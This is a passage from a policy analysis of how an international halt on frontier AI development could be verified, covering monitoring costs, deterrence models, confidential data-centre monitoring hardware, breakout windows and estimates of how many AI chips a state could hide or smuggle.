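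It takes about three times as much monitoring to deter a government that sees no danger in AI as it does to deter one with the baseline payoffs. Such a government also gains less from a halt, so it would accept less than half as much monitoring as the baseline government would.

Keeping the chance of a successful breakout to 10 per cent would also take more monitoring than the baseline countries would accept. The most they would accept catches about 49 per cent of violations within a year. The cost of monitoring would have to fall by about 71 per cent for them to accept the 10 per cent standard.

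Gan's cost of 27 is illustrative, like the other inputs. It covers only resources and leaves out the danger of exposing secrets. Coe and Vaynman include that danger but ignore the budget, because they think it is usually negligible beside the cost of an arms race or a war. If they are right, the expense of monitoring would rarely prevent an agreement, but a state might still refuse one to protect its secrets.

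### Building oversight before a deal

Some of the burden comes before any agreement. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* (Tobias Sytsma and Alvin Moon, October 2026) models rival states that are developing AGI and can't directly observe whether the others are complying. Each state first decides how closely to supervise its AI companies, over and above what it would do for domestic reasons. The states then interact repeatedly until AGI arrives, and in each period each one complies, races openly or cheats in secret.

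A government that doesn't know what its own companies are doing can't prove to other states that those companies have halted AI development. Sytsma and Moon therefore want states to treat registers of computing hardware, licences, audits and incident reports as part of their security, because these create the records that an agreement would need. Even a government with tight control over its companies, though, could refuse to show the records to a rival or could falsify them.

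Fear of catastrophe also plays a limited role in the model. A state that expects a catastrophe to harm it too has some reason not to risk causing one. But fear won't stop a state that breaks the agreement only to reach AGI first. Only the risk of detection can deter that state, and it deters less as AGI comes to seem imminent.

States may also fail to agree because each doubts that the other will make itself verifiable. Gan's numbers can illustrate this, although the calculation is neither his nor RAND's. Suppose each country must spend 0.86 on oversight before it knows whether its rival will do the same. If both spend it, each ends up with 1.64. If only one does, there is no agreement, and it gets 0.14 from the race that follows instead of 1.0. With probability $q$ that the rival builds its oversight too, building is worthwhile when

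$$1.64q + 0.14(1-q) > 1.0$$

which requires $q$ to be above about 57 per cent. Two countries that both want a halt could therefore each wait for the other to start. If oversight cost half as much, 29 per cent would be enough.

RAND finds that restraint depends on the rival for whom transparency is more costly, and suggests that a state might help that rival with technical assistance or a shared monitoring system. In Gan's example, suppose monitoring costs one country the usual amount and the other twice as much. The second would have to pay 1.72 for a gain of 1.5, so it would refuse. The first could cover the difference of 0.22 and still gain 0.41. Money can't compensate so easily for lost secrets, and RAND separately recommends investing in verification methods that don't expose them.

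RAND's model describes restraint while progress toward AGI continues, and in the model states lose the power to punish each other as AGI approaches. A halt that actually stopped progress would postpone that loss. The model also assumes that each state chooses its own level of oversight, whereas a real government would have to overcome opposition from companies that stood to lose money.

### Checking without seeing the secrets

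Arms inspections have been designed to protect secrets before. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided that they couldn't accept their own proposal either. The 1987 treaty relied on narrower inspections. According to Coe and Vaynman, the American plan covered a single missile factory, where a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type without revealing details of the others. American officials knew that the Soviets could still hide some violations. The sensor was one reason the two sides could agree. Another was that Soviet leaders had concluded that their generals opposed inspections largely to hide waste and incompetence.

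A comparable filter for AI could use hashes, which are short strings of characters that a computer calculates from files. Changing a file changes its hash, but nobody can work back from the hash to the contents. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a device on every data cable between a data centre and the outside world. The device hashes everything that passes and sends inspectors only the hashes, while the operator keeps the original data. Inspectors can later pick some hashes and demand the matching data, which the operator sends to a secure facility that inspectors trust. The facility checks the data against the hashes, reruns the computation and looks for violations without showing the data to anyone.

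Each side might suspect the other of tampering with the device, so an optical splitter gives the operator a copy of everything sent to the inspectors. The operator can then confirm that the inspectors receive only correct hashes. The operator might also try to smuggle results out by hiding them in the timing of messages or in the messages' technical labels. To prevent this, the device evens out the timing and replaces the labels the operator could choose freely with random numbers that both sides help generate.

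Its designers want the system to work in data centres with 100,000 AI chips or more. They estimate that a small team of engineers would need a few months to develop a demonstration device. But they leave several of the hardest problems to others. Guards or sensors would have to ensure that no data left by another route, such as a hidden transmitter. The secure facility would have to reproduce AI computations exactly, which is difficult because the same model can give slightly different results each time it runs. The system aims to stop the operator from getting the results of a forbidden training run out unnoticed, but it doesn't directly stop the run itself, so a cheater could train a model and leave it inside until the halt ended.

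Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states couldn't yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could probably do so after five years of serious effort. Their scheme would also need specialised hardware in data centres and a facility for confidential checks, which both sides would have to verify. Both designs depend on trust in that facility, and the CIA's use of the inspections in Iraq would give any government reason to hesitate. The equipment would also raise the budget in Gan's model, even as it reduced the harm to the monitored state's security.

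If the engineering succeeded, confidential methods could protect algorithms, weights and the content of military work in a declared data centre, but they couldn't hide its location from inspectors who had to guard its cables. These methods also wouldn't help find undeclared chips, because Cankaya and colleagues' device records only the traffic of data centres where it is installed. Inspectors looking for a hidden cluster might still ask to enter a military base, and its government could refuse for the same reason that Saddam closed his palaces to inspectors.

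## How much time a discovery leaves for a response

Inspectors may get into a suspected site too late. If the violator has already trained its model and used it to gain a lasting advantage, proof of the violation no longer helps the other states. How long those states have to respond depends on how fast a covert project can advance, and published estimates range from a few months to more than a decade.

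### Timely detection in nuclear inspections

The IAEA has the same problem with nuclear material. It starts from a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The agency then sets a goal for how quickly inspectors should notice that such an amount is missing, based on how long a state would need to turn it into a weapon. The goal is one month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and a year for uranium that needs further enrichment.

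Breakout time is how long a state would need to produce enough material for its first bomb after deciding to build one. The 2015 nuclear deal limited Iran's centrifuges and uranium stocks to lengthen its breakout time from two or three months to at least a year. That would have given other governments most of a year to respond.

These measures are useful because getting the material is the hardest step in making a nuclear weapon, as Baker explains. Inspectors who know how much material a state has, and in what form, can estimate how close it is to a bomb.

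In an AI agreement, the nearest equivalent to a significant quantity would be an amount of training compute, such as the MIRI draft's limit of $10^{24}$ FLOP. A detection-time goal would set how quickly inspectors must notice missing chips or a forbidden training run. Breakout time would be how long a covert project needs to gain a lasting advantage. The response window would be the breakout time minus the time other states need to carry out their response.

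The comparison is imperfect. Physics largely fixes the amount of plutonium a bomb needs, whereas the compute needed for a given AI capability falls as algorithms improve. Baker suggests updating any compute threshold to keep pace, but nobody knows what amount is dangerous in the first place. Diverted plutonium also stays missing from a state's accounts, while chips can be used for a forbidden job and returned to legal use before inspectors arrive. Finally, a first bomb deters enemies however many bombs they have, but a model's advantage depends on how good everyone else's models are. An estimate of AI breakout time therefore has to cover the rival's progress as well as the violator's.

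### How the window shrinks during a halt

Gan calculates such a window for a leader and a follower six months behind. When their 36-month halt begins, the leader's AI can already automate the engineering side of machine learning, a milestone called the Automated Coder.

Suppose the follower cheats on the first day. At first, about 81 per cent of its progress comes from ideas it borrows from the leader. These dwindle as it catches up, so it takes 12 months to close a six-month gap. In a simplified version of the model, where the follower's own research runs at constant speed, the catch-up time is

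$$T = \frac{\ln(1+u)}{\delta}$$

Here $\delta$ is the share of the gap that borrowed ideas close each month, and $u$ is the ratio of borrowed progress to the follower's own progress at the start. If $u$ is 3.9 and $\delta$ is about 13 per cent, $T$ is 12 months. Gan took the 12 months from an estimate by the AI Futures Project and fitted the other values to match it.

The leader keeps its lead only if it discovers the violation and restarts its own work in time:

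$$D + \ell < T$$

where $D$ is the time to discovery and $\ell$ the time needed to respond.

If both countries comply for a year before the follower cheats, their models and the visible gap between them stay the same during that year. But Gan assumes that each country's computing power keeps doubling every six months, and that research speed rises with the square root of computing power. After a year, the follower can therefore do its own research twice as fast, and it catches up in 8.6 months. After two years, it can work four times as fast and catches up in 5.7 months. The catch-up time falls more slowly than research speeds up because borrowed ideas don't arrive any faster.

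A fixed inspection standard can therefore become useless. Suppose the agreement requires inspectors to find violations within 12 months, which is just enough at the start. If the follower cheats at month 12 and the inspectors find out ten months later, they have met the standard, but the follower overtook the leader more than a month before the discovery.

A shorter window also makes deterrence more expensive. With Gan's payoffs, monitoring must have a 32 per cent chance of finding a violation within the window, so halving the window doubles the detection rate inspectors need. The last column below shows what the agreement is worth to each country after it pays for that monitoring, compared with 1.0 for an open race.

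| Months into the halt | Catch-up time (months) | Findings a month needed | Value of the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Gan's example supports a voluntary agreement only until month 18.9, when the follower's catch-up time reaches the limit of 6.9 months. By month 24, monitoring could still deter the follower, but both governments would rather race than pay for it.

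If monitoring cost half as much, a window of about 3.4 months would be enough, and the agreement would be supportable through month 31.8. Gan's calculation stops applying at that point, but the agreement doesn't fail. The halt then has less time left than the follower needs to catch up, so the leader will restart first.

Even short delays in responding make the last supportable date much earlier. It moves from month 18.9 to 14.8 if the leader needs one month to restart, and to 10.9 if it needs two. Computing power that doubles every three months instead of six also brings the date forward to month 10.9. Limiting the supply of chips would slow this growth, but a cheater could still advance through better algorithms. The threefold yearly gain from algorithms cited in the MIRI draft would help a cheater almost as much as Gan's fourfold yearly growth in compute.

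### When the rivals are nearly equal

Gan's follower depends heavily on the leader's ideas. A follower with more computing power could do more of its own research, which wouldn't slow down as the gap closed. The table shows what happens if this second follower is still six months behind.

| Share of the follower's early progress that is borrowed | Catch-up time at the start (months) | Last supportable month |
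|---|---|---|
| 81% (baseline) | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| 61% | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| 41% | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| None | 6.0 | Never |
| None, with as much compute as the leader | 4.4 | Never |

Deterring the follower in the last row takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the baseline. But if monitoring cost half as much, an agreement could at least begin, because 4.4 months is longer than the 3.4 months that would then be needed.

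If the two countries also have equally capable models, a secret advance puts the cheater ahead immediately. What matters then is how long it needs to build a decisive lead. Let $\Delta$ be the size of that lead, measured as the number of months it would take to build at full speed from the start of the halt. A country that starts cheating $d$ months into the halt gets there in

$$\tau = \frac{12}{\ln 2}\,\ln\!\left[1 + \left(2^{\Delta/12} - 1\right)2^{-d/12}\right]$$

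months. If the decisive lead is 12 months, a cheater needs 12 months at the start of the halt, 7.0 after a year and 3.9 after two. The agreement is supportable until month 12.4. If a six-month lead is decisive, no agreement is possible at Gan's monitoring cost, while an 18-month lead allows one until month 22.8.

The same reasoning applies to a leader that cheats. In his main example, Gan gives the follower 12 months to respond to the leader's violations, however late they begin. If that window shrinks too, and a 12-month advance is decisive, the example's date falls from month 18.9 to month 12.4.

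### How much the dates depend on the inputs

Gan describes the dates as conditional boundaries, not estimates of how long a treaty would last. They depend heavily on how dangerous a race is. In his main example, an open race carries a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe. With the 80 per cent chance from his own simulation of AI development, an agreement is supportable only between months 6.1 and 10.4, because the threat to resume development isn't credible before then. In a milder simulation the chance is 28 per cent, and the agreement fails within days because avoiding a less dangerous race justifies less monitoring.

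The dates also depend on the assumption that a temporary lead is valuable in itself. Gan counts the leader as having lost its position once the follower passes the frozen frontier, even though a leader that restarts on schedule still reaches the final milestone (AI that surpasses human scientists in every field) first, at month 39.6.

Other changes make little difference. If AI takes 36 months instead of 18 to get from the Automated Coder to the final milestone at full speed, the last supportable date moves only from month 18.9 to 19.1. The window also shrinks in every version that has one. But this shrinking follows from the assumption that computing power keeps growing, and Gan acknowledges that a halt might change how much countries invest in chips. A company that couldn't use new chips to train better models might buy fewer.

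### Punishment when AGI seems close

A response can also be weak because little time remains to punish the violator. For this reason, verification in the RAND model deters less as AGI approaches.

For example, suppose, using invented numbers, that cheating gains a state 6 units and that punishment takes away 1 unit a month from discovery until AGI arrives. If inspectors always discover the violation after four months, the threat works only when AGI is at least ten months away. If they have only a 50% chance of discovering it, AGI must be at least 16 months away.

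Deterrence depends on when the potential cheater thinks AGI will arrive. A government whose scientists have just made a secret discovery may think AGI is much closer than its rival does, and the rival won't know that its threats have stopped working. RAND concludes that shortly before AGI arrives, only penalties that would still apply afterward may deter cheating, and it recommends that states develop them early.

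A halt would postpone this loss of deterrence, but a government with a covert project might still see AGI approaching. The threat would weaken again once the halt ended and both sides resumed development, so a plan for the restart needs its own way of dealing with cheating.

### Why Plan A allows more than a decade

The AI Futures Project thinks other states would have much more time. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the writer Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, considers a case where China hides 1.5 per cent of its computing power and uses it to develop military AI. He reports that the group thinks this covert effort would take "somewhere north of a decade" to gain a decisive advantage through an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI.

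It seems odd at first that a covert project would need more than ten years to build superintelligence. Without a deal, according to the AI Futures Project, an open race would produce it in 2030, only about a year after the scenario's agreement.

The covert project in Plan A is slow mostly because it has a small share of the world's computing power. In that branch of the scenario, China is assumed to hide about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while the world has about 200 million at the start of 2029 and uses roughly half of them for AI research. But the small share doesn't fully explain why the project takes longer than Gan's follower, whose own research is also slow, equal to what 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute would produce. Gan's follower catches up in 12 months because it has only six months of progress to make up and can borrow most of it, while the Plan A project has to make much more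 progress.

The following calculations use Gan's formulas to estimate how long that longer journey might take, but they are not his. A leader at full speed needs 18 months to get from the Automated Coder to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The table gives the time for a hidden project that starts from the same point with a small fraction of the leader's research compute and no outside ideas.

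| Share of the leader's research compute at the start | If the hidden stock doubles every six months | If the hidden stock never grows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4.7 years | 37 years |
| 1.5% | 4.0 years | 22 years |
| 5% | 3.2 years | 12 years |

Whether the project can get new chips matters more than how many it has at the start. If its stock keeps doubling, a tenfold larger initial share saves only about a year and a half, but without new chips even a project that starts with 5 per cent needs more than a decade. Under an agreement that controls chip production, a covert project would be closer to the last column, and might do worse because chips wear out. One participant in the discussion of Plan A thought most would fail after about five years of use.

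A covert project could learn from the frontier research that Plan A would publish, which would shorten these times. In *Additional research for Plan A*, a member of the AI Futures Project replies that algorithms spread to covert projects but computing power doesn't, which is why the scenario raises AI capability mainly by adding compute and heavily limits algorithmic progress. The estimate of more than a decade depends on those limits working. If the compute needed for a given capability kept falling threefold a year, a fixed 1.5 per cent of the stock could, after 3.8 years, train what had needed the entire stock at the start. A critic in the Plan A discussion doubted that regulators could slow algorithmic progress by more than half. At half the speed, the 3.8 years would become 7.6.

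Starting capability matters at least as much, because better AI speeds up AI research. In Gan's model, the same compute produces research ten times as fast at the final milestone as at the Automated Coder. A leader at full speed therefore takes about 15 months to cover the first half of the distance and three to cover the second. By the same formulas, a hidden project that starts from the halfway point with 1.5 per cent of the leader's research compute at that time would finish in about 26 months, even if it never added a chip. Starting from the Automated Coder with the same share would take 22 years. The later start is faster because the project's models are better from the beginning and because 1.5 per cent of the leader's compute is more chips by then.

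Plan A begins about a year before the Automated Coder. *Additional research for Plan A* predicts that covert projects would be "much more worrying" if the agreement began at that milestone or later, but notes that the team had different intuitions about covert projects and remains substantially uncertain. Stealing the weights of an advanced legal model might have a similar effect to starting late, because a covert project would get a better research assistant without having to train it.

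A covert project also gains less if legal AI keeps improving. A defender of Plan A suggested in the online discussion that, for this reason, a project with 100,000 hidden chips would gain little strategic advantage under that plan. Under a long halt, the same project might slowly improve its algorithms and be only a few years from automating AI research by 2040, while everyone else had made no progress. A small project may therefore have more to gain under a strict halt, even though it would advance no faster.

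Plan A has a different weakness because it lets legal computing power grow while restricting what developers do with it. *Additional research for Plan A* reports that the researcher Tom Davidson calls this "dry tinder" because a state could quickly redirect the chips to forbidden research if the agreement collapsed. Growing compute shortens Gan's window for the same reason. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Plan A would address this by destroying the computing power built after the deal if the deal breaks down.

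### Setting inspections and deadlines by the window

If an agreement set its timetable by the visible gap between the leading models, the timetable would not change while the gap stayed the same. With Gan's baseline figures, a cheater would eventually have enough time to catch up before the response was complete. Suppose inspectors visit every six months and always recognise a violation on their next visit, and the response takes another two months. In the worst case, the response ends eight months after the violation starts. That is fast enough at the start of the halt, when the follower needs 12 months to catch up, and barely fast enough after a year. By month 18 it is too slow, because the follower needs only 7.1 months. By month 24, inspectors would have to visit at least every 3.7 months unless governments responded faster.

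Response plans need the same revision. If governments have a year to respond, they might have time for a step-by-step investigation. With only four months, they may have to agree beforehand which chips must be switched off while inspectors investigate, because negotiating that after a discovery would use up the time they need to act.

The window also limits how long a halt can safely run on its original terms. Gan suggests tightening the detection standard over time or scheduling the restart earlier. Alexander wants Plan A to achieve its aims within a decade or two, partly because a hidden project might succeed after that and because better chips and algorithms could eventually let someone train a dangerous model on academic hardware. A restart date fixed at the signing could be too late if chip production or algorithms improve faster than expected. The parties would therefore need to re-estimate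 the window regularly and be able to shorten the halt or strengthen its monitoring.

The time left for a response depends on the type of violation, just as it depends on the type of material in nuclear cases. A state that turned its large declared data centres to forbidden research could advance within months, so inspectors would need to monitor those sites almost continuously. A small hidden cluster with no new chips might take years, which would leave time for slower methods such as tracing old sales records. If the cluster's owner obtained a stolen frontier model, inspectors would have to treat the cluster as far more urgent, even though it had the same number of chips.

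## How large a hidden AI project could be

A covert project with enough chips could threaten other states within months, while a very small one might take decades. Published estimates of how many chips a state could hide range from about ten thousand to a few million. Much of the disagreement comes from their counting different things at different dates.

### Estimates of hidden chips

The AI Futures Project considers a Chinese effort to divert chips that starts a year before the Plan A agreement. It assumes that China runs the effort competently and that the United States carries out the plan's policies competently. It estimates with 80 per cent confidence that China could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The scenario's global stock in 2029 is about 200 million H100-equivalents, so China would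 obtain between 200,000 and 2.8 million H100-equivalents.

The group's median is 1.5 million, but one of its members has said that this does not account for detection. The scenario's covert-project branch uses only 500,000, and the same member thinks other states would very likely detect even a project of that size. Scott Alexander's figure of 1.5 per cent, or about 3 million, assumes that investigators trace the other 98.5 per cent of existing chips, partly from manufacturers' customer records, as *Introducing Plan A* expects. His figure is slightly above the top of the interval, so it is better read as a bad case than as the expected one.

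A researcher at MIRI guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring under the institute's draft agreement, but says nobody knows. Some would be AI chips that a state had hidden beforehand. Others might be gaming chips bought in bulk and adapted, although the researcher thinks inspectors would probably notice that.

The MIRI range is much lower than Plan A's mostly because the two estimates are for different dates. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses a figure of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. If an agreement began with that many, Plan A's percentages would give roughly 20,000 to 280,000 hidden chips, well within MIRI's range. In Plan A's scenario, the world has about ten times as many chips by 2029, so hiding the same share means hiding about ten times as many chips.

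Koopmanschap and Barten, who work at the Existential Risk Observatory, also estimate that outsiders could miss a data centre of up to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, drawing about 10 megawatts, even if nobody is trying to hide it. That number comes from a single open-source test, in which a program that classified satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out deliberately hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think 100,000 would be difficult to conceal.

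The 10-megawatt limit applies to a single site, and a country can have many. Twenty sites of 5,000 H100-equivalents would add up to 100,000, with each site still below the limit. However, each site would need its own power, cooling and staff, and each could expose the project. If every site had an independent 5 per cent chance of discovery, there would be a 64 per cent chance that other states would find at least one. More efficient chips would also help the cheater. Satellites detect a building's cooling equipment, so if new chips did twice as much work for the same power, a site at the limit would hold 20,000 H100-equivalents instead of 10,000.

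Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for, and they treat this as an approximate upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The bound is weak because ownership data doesn't show where the chips are, and public sources have located data centres housing only 15 per cent of the total. A government could also order a well-known company to hand over some of its chips and falsify the records.

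All these totals are in H100-equivalents, a measure of peak arithmetic speed. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses the unit but cautions against relying on operations per second alone. Gaming chips totaling 100,000 H100-equivalents might train a large model much more slowly than 100,000 real H100s, because gaming chips have less memory and slower connections to one another.

### Evidence from chip smuggling

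Nobody has observed a state hiding chips from an AI treaty, but smugglers have hidden a great many from the American export controls that have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The most detailed public estimate, from the research organisation Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about 3 per cent of the world's AI compute at the time and a third of China's.

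Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. First, it collected court cases and press reports of chips leaving legal channels, then scaled up the total to account for undiscovered cases. Second, it multiplied the number of sellers in China by the amount each was likely to sell. The median was about 530,000 by the first method and 700,000 by the second.

Public allegations of chip smuggling to China cover nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and almost 90% of that comes from two cases. American prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro diverted $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company that was sending servers on to China. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported about 50,000 more chips than Nvidia could count at Megaspeed's sites. Most of these allegations remain unproven, and some of the missing chips may never have reached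 China.

The estimate depends most on how much smuggling has gone unnoticed. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists have found about a quarter of the diverted compute, but it allows for anything from 10 to 80 per cent. It based the one-quarter figure partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, because nobody has measured the rate for chip smuggling.

Other evidence suggests smuggling on a large scale. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS considers these data patchy and probably unreliable. Trade records also contain signs of possible smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia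 recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the price per H100-equivalent in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents, some of which may already be included in the known cases.

ChinaTalk put the cumulative total at 452,000 H100-equivalents, well within Epoch AI's interval. But ChinaTalk started from an earlier CNAS estimate, and Epoch AI borrowed part of its method from CNAS, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears.

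The smuggled share, 3 per cent of the world's compute, is about twice the top of Plan A's interval. That is some reason to think Plan A's estimate is too optimistic, but the smugglers had an easier task than a covert project would. They had at least two years and faced much looser controls than those in Plan A. Once the chips were in China, nobody had to hide them, because selling them there is legal. The chips also went to many buyers, so a government that wanted them for one secret project would have to collect them from the companies using them.

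The smuggling of chips into China didn't stay secret. If China signed a halt and declared only the chips it had made or legally imported, the United States would have good reason to suspect that several hundred thousand were missing from the declaration, even if it couldn't find them. It could refuse to begin the halt until China accounted for them. A stock that has left no trace in court cases or trade records is a greater danger, because nobody can count it.

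Most of the hiding would have to happen before a halt began. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could track nearly all new chips, because so few factories can make them. They also think a secret factory for frontier chips is currently infeasible. A state that expected a halt would therefore do best to divert chips during negotiations, and long public negotiations would give it more time.

The table compares the estimates. The figure for Plan A's interval assumes the scenario's 2029 stock.

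| Source | H100-equivalents | What it counts | Method | Does it allow for detection? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | 200,000 to 2.8 million | Chips China could divert, starting a year before a deal | Model, 80% interval | Yes, it covers diversion without unambiguous evidence |
| AI Futures Project | 500,000 | China's hidden stock in one branch of Plan A | Scenario assumption | No, the project starts undetected |
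| MIRI | 10,000 to 500,000 | All chips that escape monitoring | One researcher's guess | Yes, these are the chips left after a search |
| Koopmanschap and Barten | About 10,000 | Smallest single site that outsiders can reliably find | One satellite-image test | Yes, but only if nobody is hiding the site |
| Koopmanschap and Barten | 10,000 to 100,000 | Single sites that might stay hidden | Authors' judgement | Yes, with active concealment |
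| Koopmanschap and Barten | About 1 million | Chips that nobody can trace to an owner | Subtraction from production figures | No |
| Epoch AI | 290,000 to 1.6 million | Chips smuggled into China through 2025 | Simulation based on court cases and press reports, 90% interval | It adds an allowance for undetected smuggling |

### From chips to training runs

The formula for training compute gives the time that a hidden stock would need for a given run:

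$$t = \frac{C}{N \times r \times u}$$

Take a run of $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. That is 500 times the MIRI draft's Strict Threshold and about 100 times the estimate for gpt-oss-120B. If a project achieves 40 per cent of its chips' peak speed, 10,000 H100-equivalents need

$$\frac{5 \times 10^{26}}{10^4 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4} = 1.25 \times 10^8 \text{ seconds}$$

or about four years. The table adds larger stocks, a less efficient project and a run ten times the size.

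| Hidden H100-equivalents | $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP at 40% utilisation | The same run at 20% | $5 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.0 years | 7.9 years | 40 years |
| 100,000 | 4.8 months | 9.5 months | 4.0 years |
| 500,000 | 29 days | 58 days | 9.5 months |

Lower-precision arithmetic could roughly halve these times. But a covert project might have trouble reaching even 20 per cent utilisation if it had to combine several types of chip at scattered sites. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes a related problem in China, where domestically made chips are spread among many developers and often defective, which makes large training runs much harder but not impossible.

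A hidden project at the top of MIRI's range would pose a very different threat from one at the bottom. With 500,000 H100-equivalents, a state could repeat the $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP run about a dozen times a year. With 10,000, a single run would take about four years. Even a successful run might only match models that other states had before the halt. To get well ahead by using more compute, the project would need something like the run in the last column, which takes 100,000 H100-equivalents four years.

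### Experiments, breakdowns and better algorithms

The table covers only the final training run, assuming it works the first time. Before that run, developers train many smaller models to choose the design, the mixture of data and the settings. Some large runs fail because of a software fault or because the model stops improving, so the developer has to go back to an earlier copy or start again. A project also needs chips to test and use the finished model.

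Suppose the final run uses a quarter of the project's computing. This fraction is invented, and it would vary a great deal between projects. The 10,000-chip project would then take 16 years, the 100,000-chip project 19 months and the 500,000-chip project nearly four months. A covert team could skip some experiments by copying published methods, but that would make the final run riskier, and the team might not be able to repeat it.

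Chips also break, and a project cut off from new supplies can't replace them. MIRI knows of no good estimate of how quickly chips fail, but failures can stop a small project from finishing while having little effect on a large one. If a tenth of the surviving chips failed each year, the four-year run on 10,000 chips would take 5.1 years. It would take 9.7 years if a fifth failed each year, and at a quarter the project would never finish, because its chips would fail before they had done enough work. With 100,000 chips, losing a fifth each year would add only about a week to the same run.

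The Institute for Progress finds that earlier generations of AI chips stayed in use for training frontier models for roughly four years. Companies retire old chips partly because newer ones are more economical, so the hardware may last longer than that. A covert project would have good reason to keep using its chips until they broke.

Better algorithms help the cheater, and can do so faster than breakdowns hurt it. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, as in the estimate the MIRI draft cites, then after three years 10,000 H100-equivalents could do in 54 days what would have taken four years at the start. The project might do best to delay training. If it spent 16 months on research and then 11 months on training, it would finish in 27 months instead of 48. If algorithms improved at half that rate, the best plan would take a little over three years.

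Both calculations assume that the covert project gets the new algorithms, either by discovering them or because others publish them. The project would depend on its own discoveries if a ban on research stopped progress everywhere else. But if researchers elsewhere kept finding better methods, inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten note that 100 H100-equivalents fit in a 12-metre container with no noticeable cooling equipment outside.

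### Researchers and ideas

A covert project needs people who can find or adapt those algorithms. MIRI puts the technical staff of the top AI companies at around 5,000 and reports a common belief that only hundreds of them are critical to frontier development. Its researcher guesses that if the top 500 stopped, everyone else could sustain perhaps 33 per cent of the current rate of progress in frontier algorithms, but calls this a gut estimate.

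A few hundred people would be easy to house, and the Soviet and Iraqi weapons programmes kept their secrets for years with far larger staffs. But leading AI researchers are well known, and their colleagues might notice if several dozen left their jobs or stopped publishing. MIRI therefore thinks checking on 500 named people doesn't look very hard. It would be harder if some lived in the cheating state, because their government could give them legal jobs as cover and control what they told inspectors.

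Watching people is also less useful if they do less of the research. The MIRI researcher assumed that people still did most of it and warned that this could change soon. If AI systems could do the work, a covert project could make up for a small staff by running many copies of a model, using its chips for research as well as training.

Many discoveries don't take much computing power. MIRI cites an early study of recent innovations in AI research and engineering. Researchers had developed and tested about two-thirds of these innovations with less computing speed than 16 H100s provide, and about two-thirds took less than $10^{22}$ FLOP of experiments. By that count, even perfectly enforced limits on chips would have blocked only about a third of the innovations. The smallest stock in MIRI's range, 10,000 H100-equivalents, could perform $10^{22}$ FLOP in 42 minutes at 40 per cent utilisation.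 A project with that stock could test more than 30 ideas of that size a day, and would probably run out of good ideas before it ran out of computing power.

Counting innovations gives a small refinement the same weight as the transformer, so it doesn't show how much of the total progress came from experiments that used little compute. A participant in the online discussion of Plan A attributed about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress to methods that depend on scale. That could be true even if most innovations took little compute to develop, provided the few that mattered most brought large gains only in large models. Some methods that work in small models fail in large ones, so a developer has to test them again at greater scale. A test of $10^{25}$ FLOP would occupy all 10,000 hidden H100-equivalents for 29 days. The project couldn't easily run the test on monitored chips, because the unapproved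 method would reveal the project.

Advances also differ in how easily a covert project could copy them. Plan A predicts that new model designs and training methods would spread easily. It predicts that other advances would be harder to pass on, such as large collections of practice tasks for training AI systems, or software and chips designed to work together. A small hidden project could keep up with what other researchers publish, but it would have to build much of the rest itself.

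### A supervised "shadow" project

Most of these quantities would become harder to estimate during a long halt. If everyone else had stopped frontier research ten years earlier, nobody could say with confidence what a covert project could do with 100,000 chips. MIRI discusses a suggestion that international authorities run a closely supervised "shadow" project to find out. The authorities would give it only as many chips as they thought a covert project might have, and use its progress to estimate roughly how far a covert project could have got.

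The MIRI researcher has mixed feelings about running a shadow project. It resembles penetration testing, in which a company hires people to break into its computers to find weaknesses. But a successful shadow project would build the kind of system the halt is meant to prevent. If international supervision made that safe, the researcher argues, there would be little need for a halt. The researcher takes no firm position and suggests leaving the question to the negotiators.

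It would also be hard for the authorities to choose how many chips to give the shadow project, since MIRI's range spans a factor of 50. A shadow project with 10,000 chips would need four years for a run that a covert project with 500,000 could finish in a month, so its slow progress could be falsely reassuring. Finding a much better algorithm also depends partly on luck, so one team's failure to find one is weak evidence that another team has failed.

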